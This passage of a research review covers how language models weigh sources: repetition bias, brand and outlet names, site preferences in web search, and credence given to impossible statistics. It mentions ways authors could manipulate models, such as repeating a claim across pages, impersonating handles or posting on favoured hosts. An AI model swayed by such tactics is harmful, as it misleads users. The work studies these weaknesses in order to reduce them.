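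Schuster and colleagues used three designs to separate the number of sources from the number of copies. In each, a more trusted source, such as an agency, gave one answer in a single table, and less trusted sources, such as social media users, gave the other answer as shown here. The last column shows the average gap that each design produced in the models' source preferences.

| Design | Sources for the rival answer | Copies of its table | Average gap |
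|---|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The models react strongly to a repeated text and weakly to a second source, although only the second source adds evidence. The second design alone can't show this, because its effect could also come from sensibly following a majority. But the effect is almost as large in the third design, which has no majority, only one user against one agency. It is small in the first, which has a true majority but no repeated text. Independent support adds about 4 points when the text already appears twice and about 6 when it appears once, while the second copy accounts for most of the rest.

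When a claim was repeated, source names still had some influence, but less than the repetition did. An author who controls several pages can therefore make up for a less trusted name by publishing the same claim on all of them.

People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. People judge a statement more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, sometimes even when they know it is false. Schuster and colleagues distinguish this from the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a majority. The effect may have a different cause in models than in people. It can appear in people who encounter a statement twice, days apart, whereas a model has both copies in its context at once and could in principle detect that they are identical.

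### Instructions and retraining as remedies

To reduce the repetition bias, the researchers instructed models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. This weakened the bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition. Also telling models to ignore simple repetition worked slightly better, but again only that model returned to its earlier preferences.

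Their second remedy is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both start as the same model, Gemma-3 4B. The teacher stays fixed, while training adjusts a small set of added parameters in the student. Each training example comes in two versions: U shows each table once, and R repeats one of them. The student should give the same answer to R as the teacher gives to U. Following the researchers' description of what each part does, the quantity that training reduces can be written as:

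L = λ · D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

The first term keeps the student's original source preferences in place, the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice, and λ sets the balance between them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

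Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer a probability of 70 per cent when each table appears once, but the student gives it 40 per cent when the rival table appears twice. The divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. If training raises the student's probability to 65 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.006. A final round of training uses the first term alone, to restore any source preferences the student has lost.

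Schuster and colleagues report in the July 2026 version of their paper that this training, combined with the instruction about credibility, reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. A reduction of 79.2 per cent would shrink a gap of 30 points to about 6. The preferences also held for types of source absent from the training examples. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

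The researchers retrained only one small model and tested it on tables whose copies were exact. A system could delete exact copies before the text reaches the model. On the open web, copies are reworded, and some pages that agree are independent, so deleting every page that repeats a claim would also remove genuine confirmation. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model could tell reworded copies from independent pages in ordinary prose.

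## Familiar names in news, research and shopping

Schuster and colleagues used invented names to show that models favour some kinds of source over others, such as government agencies over individuals. With a real name, a model can also draw on what it learned in training about that particular newspaper, journal or shop. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested real names on 12 models from six companies by changing the name attached to each text while keeping its substance the same.

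### Identical stories under different names

For the news test, the researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of short articles that told the same story in different words. They put a real outlet's name on each article and asked a model acting as a news editor which one better met journalistic standards. For the research test, they put the names of real journals or conferences on two paraphrases of the same abstract and asked which paper belonged on a seminar's reading list. In the shopping test, the two offers differed only in the name of the shop.

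Each name's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won:

P(s) = wins of s / all comparisons involving s

A name that won 30 of 40 comparisons would score 75 per cent. A model that ignored names would give every name about 50 per cent, and larger models' scores were generally further from 50. The standard deviation of the scores for news outlets was 18 points in GPT-4.1 Mini and 11 in the very small Llama 3.2 1B. For shops, it was 18 and 0 respectively. A model that always picked the first offer would also give every shop 50 per cent, so a standard deviation of zero doesn't prove that a model judged the products on their merits.

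Models with strong preferences largely agreed on which names they ranked highest, so a name that helps an author with one of these models will probably help with others.

### Credit that depends on the subject and the spelling

The choices depended on a source's field as well as its fame. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97 per cent for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. There were some odd exceptions. For papers in computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation.

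Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with a single credential, such as a follower count or the year an outlet was founded. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. But they ranked sources differently depending on whether age was given as "established in" a certain year or as the equivalent number of "years old". Some models favoured outlets with more followers on X and others favoured those with fewer, whereas every model in Schuster and colleagues' experiment favoured larger followings. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues asked about facts, while Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards.

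A real organisation can lose credibility with a language model when its name appears in an unfamiliar form. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when given the full name, but only 53 per cent when given the handle @apfactcheck and 51 per cent when given that account's address on X. Using the organisation's own web address did not cause this drop.

Most outlets kept the same rank whether the model was given their name, web address or social media handle, as long as these looked alike. Khan and colleagues warn that this makes impersonation possible. If a model recognises a brand by its spelling, it could rank a stranger's account that spells out the brand's name above the brand's own abbreviated handle. They did not test impostors, so the size of this risk is unknown. A system could reduce it by checking who controls an account and passing the result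 to the model.

### A political lean that follows the name

Khan and colleagues tested whether outlets' names still matter when the articles themselves differ. They used AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and chose the one it would publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

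Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this tendency. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when their outlets' names were swapped for those of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The smaller models chose more evenly.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured the same effect in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article that could answer it, and counted which article the answer cited:

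CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

GPT-4o's Citation Preference Index was 9.15 per cent, which means about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning articles and 45 to right-leaning ones. The other models ranged from 4.97 to 10.64 per cent. Six conventional search programs, given the same articles, scored between −2.84 and 1.64 per cent.

Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the lean, and swapping them reversed it almost completely. The models also recognised an outlet's politics much better than an article's. GPT-4o classified 64 per cent of articles correctly when given only the text, and 99.8 per cent when given only the outlet's name.

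These experiments show that the lean depends on the outlet's name, but not that models favour an outlet because of its politics. Swapping the name also changes the reputation for accuracy that comes with it. Khan and colleagues attribute the lean to higher trust in certain outlets. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to compare outlets with similar reputations but different politics.

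*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN far more often than right-leaning outlets, and that this lean was less obvious in Gemini. But 99.4 per cent of Gemini's citations were to sources outside the ten outlets studied, so there is little evidence about its lean.

Telling models to ignore their bias did not work. Khan and colleagues told models not to be swayed by preconceptions about outlets, which made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues tried a general instruction to be unbiased and another that first asked the model to analyse each article's politics, but the lean grew in nearly all cases.

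Telling models what to look for worked better. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to focus on price. Most of these sellers were not widely known, so the instruction did not have to override a strong reputation.

Dai and colleagues advise against removing outlets' names, the most direct remedy, because names also help a model tell established journalism from unverified pages. They add that a publisher could exploit the preference by placing right-leaning articles with an outlet that models regard as left-leaning.

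### How to measure a preference during a real search

In these experiments, the researchers chose the texts, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web and choose from the results. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each model wrote its own search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address. It could select any number of results but could not open the pages.

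One site's results might fit the requests better than another's. To account for this, Song and colleagues had a separate model check each result against the user's requirements without seeing the source. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers then formed matched pairs of results for the same request that came from different sites and met exactly the same requirements. For example, if a user wants an electric bicycle with a removable battery for under $2,000, an Amazon listing and a Walmart listing that both meet these two requirements make a matched pair, but an eBay listing that omits the price does not match either.

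To remove position bias, the researchers showed every list in all its rotations. Three results A, B and C appear as ABC, CAB and BCA, so each occupies every position once. If A is the Amazon bicycle and B is the Walmart one, they compare whether the model selected A when A was first with whether it selected B when B was first, and do the same for the other positions. A comparison counts as a win for Amazon if the model selected only A, a win for Walmart if only B, and a tie if both or neither.

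A site's average result would still depend on its opponents, since even a mediocre site looks good beside sites that the model rarely selects. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of all the sites together from their wins and losses. If r is a site's strength and the average site has a strength of 1, the preference score is:

τ = (r − 1) / (r + 1 + ν√r)

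The number ν reflects how common ties are. Suppose a site has a strength of 4 and ν is 5. The denominator is 4 + 1 + 5 × 2 = 15. The model selects only this site's result in 4/15 of comparisons, only the average site's result in 1/15, and both or neither in 10/15. The score is the difference between the first two, 3/15 or 0.20, so the model selects the site's results 20 percentage points more often than those of an average site. Walmart's actual score with Qwen3.5-27B was also 20 points.

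The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models for some common sites.

| Site | Type of request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| eBay | Products | −18 | +23 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology | Papers | +16 | +47 |
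| Medium, a blogging platform | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly agreed on the direction, even for sites that offer similar services, such as Booking.com and Expedia. The scores still don't isolate the effect of a site's name, because a Facebook post can mention a suitable hotel and meet every listed requirement, yet be less useful than a page where the user can book a room.

### When the worse result wins

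Song and colleagues next compared pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases in which a model selected exactly one of the two. Models chose the worse result 68 per cent of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. They chose it 2 per cent of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19 per cent of the time when both sites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and types of request.

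A disfavoured site generally affected the models' choices more than a preferred one did. For example, when GLM-5.3 Flash was shopping and had to choose between a worse product from a preferred site and a better one from a neutral site, it picked the worse product 32 per cent of the time. That figure was 84 per cent when the worse product came from a neutral site and the better one from a disfavoured site.

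The 68 per cent figure probably overstates how often users received something worse, because the checking model counted a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt showed it. A shirt from Walmart may be machine washable even if the excerpt doesn't mention it, so a model may be right to select it. Such omissions don't as easily explain the large difference between 68 and 2 per cent, unless excerpts from preferred sites are much more likely to leave out features that the products have.

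### Hiding and exchanging the web address

Two further tests show that the source information itself affects the choice. In the first, Song and colleagues removed the web addresses and any site names from results that 11 of the models had already received. They then restored the addresses, followed by the names. Restoring both raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of disfavoured sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80 per cent of the increase in the gap between the two groups.

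The second was a swap test. The researchers paired each result from a preferred site with a matching one from a disfavoured site, masked the site names in the text, and swapped only the web addresses. Each model saw the original and swapped versions in both orders and had to choose one result each time. The table shows how often five of the 12 models chose the result with the preferred site's address. If the address had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

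| Model | Products | Accommodation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59.6% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.5% | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 63.2% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.9% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.4% | 57.5% | 60.7% |

All 12 models favoured the preferred address for all three types of request, although three of the accommodation results could be due to chance. Forcing models to choose one result may make the effect look larger than it would if they could select both.

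An outsider cannot normally publish a page at Walmart's address, but some sites that models prefer host other people's content. GitHub Pages, where anyone can put up a website, scored between +8 and +17 points in searches for papers. Someone with a weak paper could gain by posting the same text there instead of on Medium.

### Known brands against unknown ones

A model can't have learned the reputation of a new brand. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how much this matters by offering three models one real skincare brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong, because the products differed only in name.

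*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that a product page with real content ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the page to rank better in AI search did not eliminate the difference.

But how someone asks a model for a recommendation can matter as much as how famous a brand is. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), models tended to name market leaders such as Google and Walmart first. When they then picked from a list of brands, they often chose smaller ones, such as DuckDuckGo and Aldi. A model's first-named brand made up 89 per cent of its initial answers but only 31 per cent of its picks from the list, about what a random draw would produce.

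Some models also recommend their own developer's products more often than other models do. Anthropic's models named the company's assistant, Claude, in 92 per cent of their answers about which AI assistant to use, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

### How training can create a preference

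Khan and colleagues suggest that models absorb the public's view of a brand from their training text. In ten large collections of training text, the researchers counted documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. What the documents say about an outlet may matter more than how often they mention it.

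Later training also affects how models score news outlets. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, one that Meta trained to follow instructions and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The spread of scores for news outlets was 19 points in the first model and 4 in the second.

Song and colleagues gave three small models a preference between shops that don't exist. They invented pairs of shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and attached them to 5,000 pairs of real product listings. In each pair, one product met one more of the user's requirements than the other. They trained the models on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and adjusts it to make the better one more likely. The better answer was always the product that met more requirements, regardless of the shop.

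Kelto's name appeared on the better product 80 per cent of the time in one version of the training data, and 50 or 20 per cent of the time in the others. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements. They repeated the experiment with two more pairs of invented shops, and with Amazon against eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. The table shows how often the models chose the shop under study.

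| Training data | Invented shops | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | About 50% | 54–63% |
| Better product in 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| Better product in 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| Better product in 20% of pairs | 25–29% | 18–25% |

A developer can therefore create a preference unintentionally by rewarding good choices from data in which one shop usually has the better product. The Amazon results also suggest a remedy, since balanced data almost removed a preference the models already had. The experiment doesn't show that existing preferences arose this way, because the companies' training data are not public.

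An earlier experiment created a similar effect with meaningless labels. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, such as one in which xyz was a queen, while those with the second always contradicted them.

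The second round of training used statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers that could confirm them. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if the statement had begun with the reliable string, so it had learned to absorb more from statements with that string than from those with the other. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in bigger models.

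Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain one result that doesn't fit this account. On questions that asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. The experiment also concerns what a model learns during training, which may differ from how it treats a document in its context. The researchers suggest that the effect could be used to teach models which sources to believe. They also warn that if many pages repeat the same conspiracy theory, the pages support one another, and a model might learn to treat them as reliable.

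Developers usually train models on text without information about where it came from, which leaves style as the main clue to its source, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested putting each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of training. An address in the prompt could then steer the trained model's behaviour. Training with scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the main benefit came from showing the model which documents belonged together. Such training could help a model learn how sources differ, but it could also give an address more influence over its answers.

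### What happens when the price is missing

When evidence is missing, a model can rely on a reputation it learned in training. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a children's shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose Walmart over eBay because it expected Walmart to be cheap.

To test this explanation, the researchers took matched pairs of products from preferred and disfavoured shops and added the same acceptable price to both. In separate tests, they told the model either that a shop's address is unrelated to the price or that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often the model chose the preferred shop's product.

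| Model | No change | Same price added | Told that the address is irrelevant to price | Told that the other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The missing price explains much of the preference in Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B, but little of it in Qwen3.5-27B. Other differences between the products may also contribute. Song and colleagues describe reversing the order of the products in each pair, but not swapping their addresses, which would help separate the effect of the address from that of the product.

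Telling a model that the address is irrelevant failed, much like the instructions to ignore bias in news. Giving it the opposite expectation worked better, but that expectation may also be false, and choosing it requires knowing in advance which shop the model disfavours. Supplying the price is better when a system can find it.

### A fault or a sensible prior

A prior is what someone expects before seeing the evidence in a particular case. If 70 per cent of one shop's shirts cost less than $50 and only 40 per cent of another's do, a buyer who wants to spend less than $50 is sensible to choose the first shop when neither listing gives a price.

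Evidence suggests that the models' expectations are partly right. Song and colleagues compared the preference scores of common sites with the average share of users' requirements that each site's results met. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' preference for a medical journal on medical subjects also seems to reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. *The Popular Get More Popular* notes that favouring well-known brands may match what the average shopper expects.

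But a sensible prior should matter less as we learn more about the particular item. Once both shirts are priced at $45, the shops' usual prices no longer help to determine which one fits the budget. Qwen3.5-27B hardly changed its choices when it had that information, so uncertainty about the price cannot justify most of its preference. The model wasn't necessarily wrong, because the shop's name could still be a guide to something else, such as delivery or returns.

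The 68 per cent result is stronger evidence of a fault, although an excerpt may omit a feature the product has. Before letting a site's reputation outweigh a requirement the user stated, an agent should at least open the page and check for the feature. Song and colleagues' agents could not open pages, so their results may exaggerate the problem for agents that can.

Even an accurate prior can be unfair to a newcomer. A new shop with better products starts without a reputation and has little chance to earn one if agents rarely select it. Song and colleagues warn that preferences could grow stronger if developers train later models on these selections. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, but argue that users and developers should be able to see and adjust them. Balanced training data weakens a preference whether or not the site has earned it, so it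 cannot determine which preferences are desirable.

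## Impossible statistics in a credible-sounding report

A model may have learned the reputation of Walmart or the BBC in training, but it has no such information about an analyst in a workplace chat. The analyst can still sound credible by describing a method and reporting exact figures. Pradhan and Goley tested whether models check such figures before relying on them. Models usually spotted an impossible figure when they reviewed a claim by itself, but when the same claim appeared among conflicting ones, it moved their estimates almost as much as a valid claim did.

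### Four sources in a workplace chat

In one of three scenarios, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a technology company keeps. A senior partner gives a personal impression, an analyst reports the result of a model, and a colleague passes on two figures, one from a bank and one from a customer of the company. The partner then asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The other two scenarios have the same structure, with a marketing team that wants to know how much revenue each dollar of advertising brought in and a health department that wants to know how many people in a county have an infection.

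Each source gives either a high or a low figure. For customer retention, the analyst says 75 or 49 per cent, the partner 85 or 45, the bank 82 or 48 and the customer 80 or 45. Depending on the combination, between none and three of the other sources agree with the analyst. The researchers also wrote six versions of the analyst's message.

| Presentation | What the message contains besides the estimate of 75 per cent |
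|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that the analyst used a model |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts and a correction for comparing several groups of customers |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 78 per cent |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
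| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a procedure that doesn't fit the task, and the number of accounts |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, with a figure for how well the model fits the data |

In some threads the partner mentioned an upcoming investment committee meeting, or a source had a conflict of interest. Varying these details and the combinations of figures produced 2,304 versions of each scenario, and every model answered each version 20 times.

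Suppose the other three sources average 82 per cent, the analyst says 49 and the model answers 53.5. The Source Preference Index is then:

SPI = (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86

The model's answer is 86 per cent of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure. If the bank agreed with the analyst and said 48, the others' average would fall to 71, and the same answer would give an index of about 0.80. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare presentations only among threads in which the same number of sources agree with the analyst. Their main results are for threads in which all three other sources contradict the analyst.

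In those threads, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 across all the threads, and the partner's apparent seniority had no effect.

### Why the interval is impossible

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could vary by chance. Its width depends on the standard error, which for a share p of n customers is:

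SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 1.7 percentage points. With 2,400 accounts it should therefore run from about 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. The analyst's interval is only 0.06 points wide, which is nearly 60 times too narrow. To get an interval that narrow, the analyst would need:

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0003² ≈ 8 million accounts

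The message itself gives the number of accounts, so anyone who knows the formula can find the flaw.

The marketing flaw is less clear. The analyst compares sales in 14 regions, some with the advertising and some without, and reports a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the advertising had no effect. One way to calculate it is to divide the regions into two groups in every possible way and find the fraction of divisions that produce such a result. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so this test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't say the analyst used this test, and others can give smaller values.

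In the health scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater data and clinical data. Measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate, and Pradhan and Goley put the limit here at 0.75 or lower. But they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so the limit is evidently not absolute, and 0.97 is implausible rather than impossible.

### Caught alone, credited in the thread

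To test whether models could find these flaws, the researchers showed them only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a separate model judged whether each review named the actual flaw. The table compares these results with the models' answers in the thread, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Model | Named the impossible interval | Named the implausible correlation | Named the marketing flaw | SPI, valid statistics | SPI, impossible statistics |
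|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 15% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 97% | 7% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 75% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 20% | 23% | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Much of the analyst's influence comes from the description of the method, which is the same whether the statistics are valid or not. Pradhan and Goley therefore measured how much the statistics added beyond this description, and found that impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much as valid ones. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.574.

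Messages that used technical vocabulary but described an unsuitable method had little more influence than a bare claim. This fits the finding by Wan and colleagues that making a web page more technical doesn't make it more persuasive. But these messages also give less detail about the data. The one about retention, for instance, leaves out the 18 months of sales records. The models may have responded to those details rather than to whether the method suited the task.

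An exact number could also have pulled the models' estimates towards it without making the analyst seem more credible. To rule this out, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. Depending on the model, 76 to 100 per cent of answers named the analyst when the statistics were impossible, compared with 7 to 36 per cent for a bare claim.

Five of the models also produced reasoning that the researchers could read. In the retention scenario, they questioned the interval in 12 to 29 per cent of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77 per cent of those trials. In one trial, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it exactly. Qwen noticed the same problem and went on "assuming it's correct".

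The models questioned the statistics in at most 6 per cent of trials in the other two scenarios. All these percentages are approximate, because another model classified the reasoning. Its classifications of whether a model had questioned the statistic matched a human reader's in 81 of 100 sampled trials.

### When is it wrong to follow the analyst?

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect invalid statistics but don't use this ability when combining several sources. Some of their results support a narrower conclusion.

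The threads have no correct answer, and the analyst is often the only source who describes any data. An impossible interval might be invented, or it might be a typing error in an otherwise sound analysis. A careful reader could notice it and still consider the analyst's estimate the best available. Pradhan and Goley allow for this, arguing that relying on a good method is reasonable but that impossible statistics should earn a source no more trust than no statistics at all.

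Three of the six models come close to this standard in the retention scenario, where the flaw is clearest. The researchers measured how far a model's estimate moved when each source switched between its high and low figures, then calculated the analyst's share of the total movement. For example, if the analyst's switch moved the estimate by 12 points and the movements from all four sources added up to 30, the analyst's share would be 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if all four had equal influence.

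| Model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval little or no credit. The other three models gave it between half and two thirds of the credit they gave a valid one. These shares cover threads with different numbers of allies, but Opus also discounted the interval when the analyst had no allies. Asked which source it would rely on most, Opus chose the analyst in 94 per cent of answers when the message described only the method, and in 52 per cent when it included the impossible interval. OLMo chose the analyst in 97 per cent of answers with the method only and 99 per cent with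 the impossible interval.

In the marketing scenario, impossible statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence as valid ones, but the models rarely recognised the flaw even in isolation. They failed there mostly because they lacked the knowledge to spot it. The health scenario is better evidence for Pradhan and Goley's interpretation. Five of the six models usually identified the implausible correlation when they reviewed the claim, yet in all six, it gave the analyst a larger share of influence in the thread than the valid correlation did.

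When models review the analyst's message instead of making an estimate, they don't see the other three sources, and they are also asked to look for errors. The task may therefore matter more than the presence of other sources. Showing a model only the analyst's message and asking for an estimate could separate the two effects. Reasoning doesn't explain the difference between reviewing and estimating, because the four models that could answer with or without it showed the same overall pattern both ways.

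People make similar mistakes. Pradhan and Goley cite research in which meaningless equations made studies look better to non-experts. They suggest that people, unlike models, stop trusting precise figures once they are recognisably impossible, but their experiment had no human participants.

### What a probe detects

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program for predicting a property of the text from these activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to how neuroscientists use brain scans to work out what information a brain represents.

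Pradhan and Goley built one probe to separate sound methods from unsuitable ones and another to separate valid statistics from impossible ones. For each, they averaged the activations for the two kinds of thread and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₂

A new thread with activations h gets the score w · h, which is high if its activations resemble those of the first kind of thread more than those of the second. The researchers measured a probe's accuracy as the probability that a random thread of the first kind scores higher than a random thread of the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

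They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so a probe that had only learned marketing terms, for example, would fail on threads about infections. The probe for methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, so these models represent methodological language in partly the same way across subjects. The probe for statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing, and a more flexible kind of probe did no better.

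The descriptions of unsuitable methods in any two scenarios had at most 17 per cent of their words in common, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the success of the probe for methods. Removing the effect of message length lowered OLMo's score only to 0.79, and removing the effect of jargon left scores of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) found that models' internal features linked the quality of scientific texts to descriptions of rigorous methods and, less clearly, to specialist jargon.

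Pradhan and Goley suggest that training text explains why only one of the probes transfers. Methodological language is a fairly good sign of quality in published work, but published statistics are almost always consistent, so that text contains few examples of impossible ones. They didn't test this explanation directly, though results from successive stages of OLMo's later training are consistent with it. From the first stage to the last, the difference in the index between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

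Pradhan and Goley also report that the signal for valid statistics is present when a model reads the claim alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, and falls to chance in the thread. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their measure gives a perfect score to a probe that is always wrong. A probe built on the health scenario ranked every retention claim backwards and received a score of 1. The impossible claims about retention and marketing also both contain very small p-values, so a probe might detect those rather than the flaw.

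The information also remains in the model's activations. Within the retention scenario, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But the researchers did not find a general representation of invalid statistics that works across subjects.

A probe can also score highly by using a shortcut. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied models that read images of news pages. A simple probe separated trusted from distrusted outlets perfectly at every layer, including the first. But probes often learned randomly assigned labels too, which showed that a probe could succeed by recognising the outlets' names. Even without this shortcut, a probe's success shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

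### What causal tracing adds

Causal tracing tests whether part of a text affects the answer. Pradhan and Goley first ran a model normally, then added random noise to its representation of the analyst's method and statistics. Finally, they restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original answer returned:

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

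Each term is the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. Suppose this average is 7.2 in the original run, 4.8 with noise and 6.6 after the researchers restore one layer. The recovery is then (6.6 − 4.8) / (7.2 − 4.8) = 0.75, so much of the effect of the analyst's wording passes through that layer.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's wording helped most in the earlier layers, while the position where the model was about to write its estimate mattered in the later ones. The results for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. OLMo showed the same general sequence in the one scenario the researchers tested. Both models had to give an estimate without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to long reasoning.

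The tracing also showed that the analyst's wording strongly affected the estimate when the other sources all disagreed with the analyst, but had almost no effect when most of them agreed. Pradhan and Goley interpret this as a gate, in which agreement among the sources controls how much the presentation matters.

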